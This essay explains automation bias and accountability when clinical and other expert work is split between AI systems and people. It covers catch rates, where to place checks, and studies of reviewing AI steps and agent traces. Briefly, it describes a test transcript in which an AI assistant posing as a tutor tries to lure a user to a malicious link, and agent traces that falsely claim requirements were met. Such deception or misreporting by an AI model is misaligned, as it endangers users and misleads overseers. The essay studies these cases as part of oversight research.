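# Automation bias and accountability when expert decisions are split into steps

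## What it means to split an expert decision into steps

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, aviation researchers described it first, and later studies found it among doctors who take advice from software. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The two are connected whenever an organisation divides an expert's work between people and machines, because the person who signs the result may have accepted parts of it that nobody examined.

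A doctor who reads the referral letter, looks at the scan and chooses the treatment herself sees all the evidence and answers for the whole outcome. When such a decision is split up, the smallest unit is a step, a piece of work assigned to one person or one system. At a handoff, one step's output becomes the next step's input. A check is any point at which a person or a system can reject an earlier step's output.

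### One patient, four steps

In an invented example, a family doctor refers a man with a fever and a bad cough to a hospital. The doctor writes a four-page referral letter and mentions on the third page that penicillin once sent the man into anaphylactic shock. At the hospital, a language model condenses the letter into half a page. A second program marks a suspicious area on his chest scan. A radiologist reads the scan and writes a report, and a physician then decides on the treatment.

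| Step | Receives | Passes on | Works without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising software | The full letter | A half-page summary | The patient |
| Flagging software | The scan | The scan with one area marked | The letter and the summary |
| Radiologist | The summary and the marked scan | A written report | The letter and the patient |
| Physician | The summary, the report and the patient | A treatment | The letter, the scan and the mark on it |

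Suppose the summary leaves out the allergy. The flagging software handles only images, so it can't catch the omission. The radiologist probably won't notice it either, because she is looking for pneumonia and a penicillin allergy has no bearing on that. The physician reads the report of pneumonia and a summary with no mention of an allergy, and she prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

She could have opened the letter or asked the man, but either would have been an extra task, and nothing on her screen suggested it was necessary. The mark on the scan is much easier to check because the radiologist sees it with the scan and can compare the two at a glance. The summary is shown in place of the letter, so she can't tell what it leaves out, however carefully she reads it.

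Missing facts seem to be a common failure of such software. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on summaries built into the patient record. The physicians mostly liked the summaries, but when they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. The sample is small, and the comments could well undercount omissions, because a physician who relies on a summary may never learn what it left out. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger test of machine-written clinical notes, in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%.

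Most such errors are probably harmless. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits, written by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, and rated the average potential for harm of a single error as low. But a low average can hide rare errors that can kill, such as leaving out a penicillin allergy.

### The four stages of automation

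*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. At the decision stage, for instance, in increasing order of automation, a system might list some options, recommend one, act unless a person objects in time or, at the highest level, act without asking anyone.

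The steps of the example map onto these stages only roughly. Summarising the letter is mostly acquisition, since the software gathers and filters facts. Marking the scan falls between acquisition and analysis. A bare outline only directs the radiologist's eye, but if the software adds a probability of pneumonia, it also interprets the image for her. The radiologist's own reading is analysis, and if her report also recommends a treatment, she has started on the decision. The physician makes the decision, and a pharmacist and a nurse carry it out.

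The summary is the step most likely to be misclassified. Writing one involves analysis, because leaving a fact out of half a page amounts to judging that the fact doesn't matter. A hospital may still regard it as information gathering and see little need to check it. Sometimes the analysis is plainly visible. The chart-review study describes a summary in which a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) had become "severe", a change that could push a physician towards the wrong treatment.

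Research covers some steps much more than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of these, 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation, the radiologist's step, and 11 with administration and documentation, which includes the summary. Anyone designing the first step of such a workflow therefore has to rely heavily on findings about later steps.

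### Automation bias and what resembles it

Mosier and colleagues formally define automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* stresses that clinicians can make this error even when they have information that contradicts the advice. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

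If the flagging software marks a harmless shadow and the radiologist reports pneumonia because of the mark, she makes a commission error. If the physician prescribes amoxicillin because the summary listed no allergy, she makes an omission error. (The word does double duty here. The software omitted a fact; the physician's omission error is her failure to look for it.)

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe from a list of medicines in each of nine invented cases. Every list contained one medicine dangerous for that patient. In three cases the software warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three it gave no warning about it and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the last three there was no warning software. The researchers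 told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check against a drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

| | No software | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the student missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Cases in which the student withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

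Students without any software missed the dangerous medicine about half the time, so only the 28.7 percentage points between the first and third columns count as automation bias; the rest is ordinary error. Without a control group, the whole 77.8% would have seemed to be caused by the software. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found that only a few of the studies it reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. The students in this experiment also worked in a simulation, on a single step. Applying the result to a physician three handoffs downstream is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

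The middle column shows why relying on a machine is often the right policy. Students missed far fewer dangerous medicines with correct alerts than they did alone. Whether reliance helps depends on how often the system is right. If missing a dangerous medicine and withholding a safe one are counted as equally bad (which no clinician would do), these figures imply that students would make as many errors with software that was correct in about two thirds of cases as with no software at all. With more accurate software, they would make fewer errors than they would alone. This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that students would treat a better or worse system just as they treated this one. But it does show that accepting one of a system's errors is not proof of bias. A person who follows a system with a good record on similar cases, and who looks further when something seems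 off, is relying on it justifiably and will still sometimes be wrong.

Complacency means monitoring a system too little over a stretch of work, while automation bias affects how a person reaches a particular decision. A radiologist who stops looking outside the marked areas late in a long list of scans has become complacent. One who studies a marked shadow, doubts that it is pneumonia, and reports pneumonia anyway because the software marked it shows automation bias without complacency. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, complacent users are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

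Authors define automation bias differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate it from complacency by how the machine fails. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. Under Mosier's definition, both failures can lead to automation bias. That definition is more useful for work split into steps, because a physician can trust an incomplete summary without being inattentive.

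The distinction affects the remedy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded from earlier experiments that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so a lighter load ought to help. The remedy for automation bias is less clear. Lyell and Coiera found this bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was laborious to verify, and they suggested reducing mental load. But in the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases measurably changed the bias, so reducing interruptions may not be enough.

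Anchoring on a colleague differs from automation bias. Anchoring is the habit of staying too close to the first opinion one hears, whoever gave it. A physician who accepts a radiologist's report without a second thought is deferring to a person who can explain their reasons and admit to doubts. But when work is divided, the same decision can involve both anchoring and automation bias. If the radiologist's report rests on the software's mark, the physician is accepting machine output under a colleague's name, and may do so even if she would never have trusted the software directly.

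It is not yet known whether language models make any of this worse. The paper on psychologists cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a language model's wrong diagnostic advice, so the bias does extend to such systems. Their fluent, confident prose could plausibly make it stronger than older software did, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

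### Who is responsible for the missing allergy

The man takes the amoxicillin and goes into shock. "Who is responsible?" can mean several things at this point, and they have different answers.

Causal responsibility belongs to everyone and everything that contributed to the harm. The summarising software, the company that built it, the manager who put the summary on the screen in place of the letter, and the physician who didn't ask about allergies all share it, while the radiologist has almost none.

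Accountability falls on fewer people. Software cannot be held accountable, because nobody can discipline a program or make it justify itself to a patient. The physician is accountable because she has to explain the prescription to the patient, the hospital and perhaps a licensing body. "I relied on the summary" is a weak explanation because, according to the chart-review study, the physician has a duty to verify the summary, given the technology's current state. But she may not have had time to compare it with the four-page letter. The manager who chose the screen layout might never have to explain anything to anyone, even though the manager's causal share may be larger than hers.

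Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Depending on the country and the contracts, the physician, the hospital that employs her, or the software company could be liable. The liable party can differ from the accountable one, as when the hospital pays the damages but the physician has to explain what happened. Paying damages also doesn't oblige anyone to find out how the information about the allergy got lost.

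Splitting the decision therefore raises three questions. The first is whether later steps catch earlier errors. A check's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and it matters a great deal when a hospital lets one program feed the next in an AI chain and a person checks only the last output. The second is whether people keep the skill to catch errors. A radiologist who rarely reads an unmarked scan may lose the ability to do it well, which is called deskilling. The third is whether anyone answers for the whole decision. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it. The example shows how accountability can be lost, since the radiologist read the scan correctly and the physician chose a usual drug for the illness and the history in front of her.

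## Where to place the checks

Nobody at the hospital compared the summary with the letter. Doing so would probably have saved the man from the amoxicillin, but it would have taken a few minutes for every patient, and most checks would have found nothing. The time a check takes is easier to count than the errors it prevents. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how a firm divides a sequence of steps between people and AI. The model explains why intermediate checks disappear, and its assumptions show when removing them is a mistake.

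### Why firms remove intermediate checks

In the model, the firm wants to complete a fixed sequence of steps with as little working time as possible. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and the output goes into the next AI step without anyone checking it.

Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. She might do the first and last steps herself and ask an AI system for the report in a single request, leaving it to fetch and analyze the data. The three AI steps form a chain in which fetching and analysis are automated, while drafting is augmented because she reads the draft.

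If the last output is wrong, the worker has the AI attempt the whole chain again, and she repeats this until the output is right. The human time she can expect to spend is

t_r / (q_l × ... × q_r)

where t_r is the time it takes to prompt the AI and verify the last output once, and each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right, from the first step of the chain (l) to the last (r). Multiplying the chances gives the probability that a single attempt succeeds at every step. If a check takes 4 minutes and half of all attempts succeed, she needs two attempts on average and spends 8 minutes.

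Adding another AI step to the chain lowers the chance of success but doesn't add a check. Giving the same step to a person breaks the chain, so the firm pays for that person's work and may also have to pay for a check on the AI output before it. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham quotes Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, on the benefit of leaving the step to AI: "You're saving on human time cost."

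### A chain that gives AI the wrong step

The paper works through an example with three steps. The last column below applies the formula to each step on its own.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to verify one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

A firm that decided each step separately would give the first two steps to a person and the last to AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three steps as a chain, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565, about one in four, and the expected time is 4 / 0.2565 = 15.6.

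The AI therefore does the middle step, although a person does it in about half the time. The reason is the first step, which takes 25 units to do by hand and just as long to verify, while the AI almost always gets it right. The chain avoids both the work and the verification, but only if the AI also does the middle step, which lies between the first step and the quick check at the end.

The firm could add a check after the middle step for only 1.1 more units of time. By the same formula, a chain of the first two steps takes 3.5 / (0.95 × 0.3) = 12.3, and the last step on its own takes 4.4, for a total of 16.7. A firm that only minimises time would still leave this check out, but a firm that worried about errors would probably keep it, because it comes right after the step that causes most of the failures.

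### What the final check has to do

The figure of 15.6 is based on the assumption that the final check catches every failure. Demirer and colleagues also assume that steps fail independently, that every retry has the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, and that the final check takes the same time however many steps came before it.

It would be hard to defend the last of these in many workplaces.

 

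Verifying the first step on its own takes 25 units, but a reviewer at the end of the chain has only 4 units to notice a failure in that step. Sometimes the reviewer can, such as when the dates in the report show that the AI fetched data for the wrong year. But a recommendation to give amoxicillin wouldn't reveal that the summary had left out an allergy.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain might take longer to verify, but they reply that chaining still saves time as long as each added step adds less checking time than the step would take on its own. That is true, but in their example the chain beats the step-by-step assignment only while one check takes less than about 9.1 units (35.4 × 0.2565). A worker who verified all three steps at the times in the table would spend 32.5 units on each attempt and about 127 units in total.

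Retries are often not independent either. A language model that omits an allergy because it is mentioned in passing on the third page may well omit it again on the next attempt. A careful worker would eventually stop retrying and do the work by hand, and the formula leaves out the time this takes.

Dependence between steps can raise the chain's success rate. If the AI fails on the same difficult cases at every step, the failures overlap, and the chain in the example could succeed up to 30% of the time instead of 26%. But retrying is least likely to help in those cases.

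### When the final check misses errors

The next calculation is not in the paper. It uses the paper's numbers and assumptions, changing only the catch rate, and assumes that the worker never rejects a correct output.

Suppose the AI makes 10,000 attempts at the three-step chain and gets 2,565 right and 7,435 wrong. A worker with a catch rate of 90% accepts all the right ones and misses a tenth of the wrong ones, about 744. She accepts 3,309 outputs in all, of which about 22% are wrong. Her 10,000 checks take 40,000 units of time, or 12.1 per accepted output.

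| Catch rate | Measured time per accepted output | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6 | 0% |
| 99% | 15.2 | 3% |
| 90% | 12.1 | 22% |
| 50% | 6.4 | 59% |
| 0% | 4.0 | 74% |

The measured time per accepted output falls as the check gets worse, because a worker who misses an error doesn't order a retry. A manager who looks only at this measure will therefore rate a careless checker above a careful one.

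If an AI never gets the three steps right, a worker who catches 88% of wrong outputs will still accept a wrong output after about eight attempts on average, having used 33 units. Absurdly, this looks more efficient on paper than doing the job properly, which takes 35.4 units.

A catch rate of 90% may also be optimistic. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students who received wrong alerts caught the dangerous medicine in only about 22% of cases, though their task was different, so that rate doesn't apply directly here.

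A check has to catch a larger share of errors when more of the outputs reaching it are wrong. If a person does the first two steps without error and AI does only the last, the same worker, still catching 90% of errors, sees 100 wrong outputs in every 1,000 and lets 10 through, so about 1% of what she accepts is wrong. To do as well at the end of the chain, she would need to catch about 99.6% of errors.

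The chain might still be worth using when wrong outputs do little damage. At a 90% catch rate, it saves about 23 units per case compared with the step-by-step assignment but adds about 21 wrong outputs per hundred cases. The two arrangements break even when a wrong output does about 109 units of damage, which is less than two hours of someone's time if the units are minutes. The chain is therefore the better choice when the likely error is a clumsy sentence in an internal memo, but not when an error could lead to anaphylactic shock.

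### Where chains are likely to form

The order of the steps affects how many checks a firm drops. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The manual time, verification time and chance of success are (8, 6, 0.7) for each good step and (6, 3.5, 0.3) for each bad one. If the good and bad steps alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 units of time. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, so the output of one goes unchecked. Those two steps then take 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 units instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2.

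Burnham's article compares teaching with tutoring. A teacher prepares material in advance, so several steps suited to AI can follow one another in sequence. A tutor goes back and forth with the student, which interrupts any such sequence.

The paper's fragmentation index measures how scattered the steps suited to AI are. To define it, Demirer and colleagues imagine a planner who can foresee which steps the AI will get right on the first attempt. The planner turns each unbroken run of successes into a chain, or does the run by hand if that is cheaper, and handles every other step separately in the cheaper way. The index is the expected cost of this plan. If every verification takes one unit of time and no step takes less than that by hand, it equals

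sum of (1 − q_i) × min(t_i, 1/q_i) + sum of q_i − sum of (q_{i−1} × q_i)

where t_i is the manual time for step i. The first sum is the cost of the steps that fail, and the other two together give the expected number of successful runs, each of which needs one check. Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It grows when reliable steps are neighbours, and the index falls. Demirer and colleagues prove that under these conditions the index lies between a quarter and five quarters of the lowest cost the firm can actually achieve, so it is a rough guide and not an estimate.

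For someone designing checks, a low index is a warning, because it marks the workflows in which dropping checks saves the most time.

A small improvement in AI can also take a person out of a hard step long before the AI does that step reliably. In another of the paper's examples, AI quality is a number from 0 to 1, and the firm has one hard step and one easy one. Below 0.5, people do both. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above 0.92, AI does both steps and a person checks only the end result. When AI first takes over both steps, the chain still fails on about six attempts in ten.

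### Evidence that AI use clusters

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two collections of data. O\*NET, a US government database, breaks more than 850 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks, which they treat as steps. For each task, they used human ratings of whether a language model could halve the time it takes, and data on actual use from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET doesn't record the order of the tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini, a language model, to put them in the most reasonable order.

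The other collection is a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, from the American Productivity & Quality Center. Practitioners recorded the order of its 13,482 steps themselves. The catalogue has no information on AI use, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task, where they found a match.

In both collections, steps done with AI appeared next to each other more often than they would by chance. The average run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the catalogue, so long chains are still rare. In O\*NET, a step was 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the step immediately before or after it did. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations or kinds of activity.

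The results on fragmentation are mixed. Among processes in the catalogue with the same share of AI-suited steps, those where these steps were more scattered used less AI. In O\*NET, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. They suggest that the effect appears only where the order of steps is well measured. This is plausible, but only 4% of the catalogue's steps carry a label for actual AI use.

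The machine-generated order is a weakness because a language model might list similar tasks side by side. Similar tasks tend to suit AI equally well, so the model's ordering could have produced some of the clusters. The researchers reached the same conclusions with ten other prompts, and their method recovered known orders "to a substantial degree" in the catalogue and in eight logs of real processes. The catalogue avoids the ordering problem, but neighbouring steps with similar wording may have received their labels from the same O\*NET task, which would also produce clusters.

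Neither collection records whether anyone looked at the output between two steps, which is a more serious gap when deciding where to place checks. Someone who uses Claude for two consecutive steps may have run them as a chain or read the first result carefully before going on. The data therefore support the claim that AI use clusters, but they don't show that organisations have removed checks. Demirer and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causal effects.

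### Tasks that are hard to separate

Before a firm can hand a task to AI, it has to separate that task from the rest of someone's job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can assist with one of them while a person remains responsible for both, or it can take over that task and leave the person with the other. If separating the tasks is cheap, the job is a weak bundle, and AI takes over part of it. If separating them is expensive, the job is a strong bundle, and the person keeps all of it and does it better with AI's help.

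In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why tasks can form a strong bundle, one that is hard to split. First, nobody may be able to predict which tasks a case will require. A manager at a customer service firm in Hangzhou, which had used its own AI model for two years, said that separating routine from delicate enquiries would require too much coordination because work would constantly switch between AI and people. Second, doing one task can improve another. For example, a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient and reading the record. Third, it can be hard to tell whose contribution caused a bad result, as when AI drafts a document and a person signs it.

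The paper is about jobs and wages, so applying it to errors is an inference. But the radiologist in the hospital example sees neither the letter nor the patient, which suggests that the hospital has split a strong bundle as if it were a weak one. When one doctor did all the work, she would have read about the allergy while making the diagnosis. The hospital didn't replace that check when it divided the work because nobody had counted it as one.

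AI also makes such splits easier. Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the context that people lose between tasks. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to shorten handoffs by summarising earlier work. They note that some points in a workflow suit a handoff, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, because a short description is enough for the next person. In the middle of a piece of work, the next person has to reconstruct what the previous one knew. However, their model measures only the time a handoff takes, so a summary that saves ten minutes but omits a patient's allergy would count only as a gain.

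It is unclear how far firms are splitting jobs. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report from OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, describes direct evidence from real projects as limited. In its data, AI-related job postings listed slightly more tasks than other postings and combined them in less familiar ways. This gives reason to doubt that AI always narrows jobs, although a posting shows only what a client wanted and not how the work went.

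### A procedure for placing checks

None of these papers tests where checks work best. The following procedure draws on the weaknesses of the model and on the hospital example.

1. **List what each handoff loses.** For every step, write down what the next person or system receives and what it no longer sees, as in the table of the hospital's four steps.

2. **Put a check before every action that nobody can undo.** Giving a drug is one such action, and so is filing a brief or sending a payment. The person who checks needs a source of evidence other than the chain's own output. A nurse who asks the man about allergies before the first dose needs only a few seconds, and her question works even if the summary is wrong.

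3. **Put a check where evidence is about to disappear.** Someone should compare the summary with the letter while both are still in view. If a full comparison takes too long, the check can cover only the facts that could do the most harm, such as allergies and current medicines. The hospital could also copy those passages into the summary word for word.

4. **Check each remaining kind of error where it is cheapest to see.** For the mark on the scan, that is the radiologist's step. In the three-step example, verifying the first step separately takes about 26 units, but adding a check after the middle step costs only 1.1 more than the full chain.

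5. **Compare the cost of each check with the harm it prevents.** Suppose that one summary in 200 leaves out a dangerous fact, that a two-minute check finds 90% of these omissions, and that later steps would have caught half of those anyway. The check then prevents one dangerous error in about 440 summaries, at a cost of roughly 15 hours of work. (These numbers are invented; a hospital would have to measure its own catch rates.) Fifteen hours is a reasonable price for preventing anaphylactic shock and far too much for correcting a misspelt street name.

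6. **Repeat the exercise when the software or the order of steps changes.** An upgrade can make a longer chain look worthwhile overnight. Before anyone removes a check to take advantage of it, they should find out which errors that check has been catching and whether any later check has the evidence to catch them.

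## Checking each step or only the result

A reviewer who doesn't look closely enough will miss errors, even when the check is in the right place. Reviewing step by step ought to make close checking easier, because it replaces one hard question with several easier ones. A nurse can much more easily tell whether a summary lists every allergy in a letter than whether a whole treatment plan is sound.

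Lyell and Coiera call the difficulty of telling whether a machine's output is right "verification complexity". They proposed that people verify less when verifying takes more mental work. This is still a hypothesis. The prescribing experiment didn't confirm it, and it doesn't clearly favour checking each step. Dividing a review into steps makes each check easier but usually adds to the total work, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of time may do every check badly.

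### An experiment on the division itself

Very few experiments compare doing the same work in one step with doing it in several. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 crowd workers judged whether ten claims were true. Each claim combined three smaller facts. One claim, for example, was true only if the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it.

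An AI system had split each claim into its three parts, retrieved three Wikipedia excerpts for each part and reached a verdict. It was right about seven claims and wrong about three. Participants first judged the claim from the excerpts, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. They worked in one of four ways:

- One group judged the whole claim in one step and then saw only the AI's verdict.
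- Another did the same but also saw the AI's answers to the three parts along with its verdict.
- A third group judged each part separately before seeing any of the AI's answers.
- The last group worked like the third but also had to rate how useful each excerpt was.

The table gives the share of correct final answers. The last two columns are averages calculated from the paper's results for the individual claims.

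| Way of working | All ten claims | Seven claims with correct advice | Three claims with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, verdict only | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| One step, AI's steps shown | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Step by step | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Step by step, rating the evidence | 62% | 74% | 32% |

The AI alone scored 70%, so only the people who worked in one step and saw just the verdict did about as well.

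Showing the AI's steps made people more likely to accept bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, people who saw only the verdict kept their answer 73% of the time on average, compared with 47% for people who also saw the steps. The intermediate answers may have looked like supporting evidence, although they came from the same system as the verdict.

People who worked through the parts themselves kept a correct answer 65% of the time, so stepwise work undid much of that damage. But they also rejected more good advice, and their accuracy on the seven claims with correct advice fell from 86% to 80%. He and colleagues think judging the parts made participants more critical of the AI, and that participants' own mistakes on the parts then led them to reject correct verdicts. The two groups that worked step by step judged about 27% of the parts wrongly.

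### Why stepwise work helped on one claim and hurt on another

The most striking gain was on a claim about a species of moth, where the AI gave wrong advice. Accuracy rose from 9% with one-step work to 26% with stepwise work. On a claim about a luxury train company, where the AI was also wrong, accuracy fell from 33% to under 15% with stepwise work.

The moth claim was false and the train claim was true, which may explain the difference. Across all ten claims, working step by step lowered accuracy on the true ones from 75% to 63% and raised it on the false ones from 66% to 69%. People who worked this way seem to have answered "false" more often, whatever the AI advised. That makes sense, because a three-part claim is true only if every part is true, so doubting one part is enough to reject the claim.

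The results for two claims on which the AI gave correct advice fit this explanation. Each claim contained a part that the excerpts couldn't settle. Accuracy on the true one fell from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on the false one barely changed. The gain on the moth claim may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer "false" more than an improvement in spotting the AI's mistakes, though ten claims are too few to be sure.

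If the same thing happens in other work, the rule for combining the parts will affect which errors a stepwise review produces. A hospital that gives a drug only when every item on a list is in order will withhold more of the dangerous doses, but also more of the safe ones. That may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill but not for a routine painkiller.

### Whether more careful people do better

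He and colleagues also split the people who had worked step by step in half by how accurately they had judged the parts. The more accurate half got 70% of the final answers right, and the less accurate half got 58%. The researchers take this as support for the idea that stepwise work helps when people think enough about the intermediate steps.

But accuracy on the parts reflects reading skill as well as diligence, and a skilled reader would probably do better on the whole claim too, however the work was organised. This correlation therefore doesn't show that making people more careful would improve their answers. Even the better half only matched the average of everyone who worked in one step.

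The requirement to rate the excerpts is a fairer test of diligence because the researchers imposed it regardless of ability. Accuracy fell, and that group reported more mental effort than any other. The participants were crowd workers paid a flat fee plus five pence per correct answer. A pharmacist checking a dose has better reasons to persist, but she can also get tired.

### When the software chooses the parts

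He and colleagues used only claims that the AI had split up correctly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the quality of the split could affect the results. The language model GPT-5-mini divided each question into parts, nine on average, answered every part and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. If its confidence was below 0.8, a person had to answer that part. People could also override the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers to the parts into a final answer.

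The researchers tried this on questions where the model had been least confident. The table compares the results on the 122 questions kept for testing with those of people working without help and of the AI alone. Each human result is the majority answer of about three people.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | People given the uncertain parts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up on the web | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
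| Reading a long story | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 30% | 38% |

The web questions provide the strongest support for dividing the work. Each part was a fact that someone could look up separately, people handled about half of the parts, and the combined result was better than that of people or AI alone. But the gain was two questions out of 20, and the gain on the hard academic questions was also two.

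Human checking explains little of the gain in reading, because people had to answer only 0.5% of those parts. GPT-5-mini did almost all the work and scored the same as it did alone.

On graduate-level science, the method did much worse than people without help. Many of these questions require someone to weigh several constraints together. Sometimes GPT-5-mini was confident about every part, sent none of them to a person and still reached the wrong answer. (The comparison slightly flatters the unassisted people, because the correct option was always listed first and they chose the first option unusually often.)

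In the deception tasks, people read a transcript and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues' summary reports a gain of zero points, but accuracy itself was zero, whereas people alone had got nine of the 17 transcripts right. In one transcript, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation. None was about whether the assistant could be trusted, so answering all ten correctly would not have helped.

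The hospital's division of work had a similar gap, since nobody had the task of asking whether the man could safely take penicillin.

### Did people see the AI's answers?

Xu and colleagues found no sign that people relied too heavily on the AI when working on the uncertain parts. In their analysis, they attribute this to people answering the parts without seeing the model's answers. But in their method section, interface appendix and screenshot caption, they describe an AI answer displayed with each part. These descriptions are probably right, since they agree with one another and explain how people could override an answer. The remark in the analysis may mean only that people didn't see a proposed final answer.

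The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether hiding the AI's answers protects people from its errors, and it isn't good evidence of low reliance either. Compared with people working alone, accuracy was 8 points lower on questions the AI got right and 1 point higher on questions it got wrong, but the researchers couldn't distinguish either difference from zero. GPT-5-mini also produced the final answer, so a person could have corrected a part without changing the outcome.

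### Reading a record of the steps

AI agents are programs that carry out a task over several steps on their own. Many keep a trace, a record of what they did that a person can read afterward. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser.

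One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

Shortening the trace created a different problem, because a flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there. In the second study, people who saw the agent's work as a flowchart caught 39% of the wrong answers, while people who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions caught 65% but took longer. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the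 agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a redesigned display that added requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. People found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but the published averages suggest that they rejected the same number of wrong answers with either display, 13 of 24.

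The new display made people more confident, most of all when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements caused the increase. The display also showed a check mark when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement.

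### Trusting a result that passes its tests

Programmers can often judge a result more quickly by running automatic tests on it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when a program passes the tests but is still wrong. They gave 36 programmers six tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the tests, and in two it contained a silent defect, an error that the tests didn't catch. The researchers told the programmers in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

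The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a further check.

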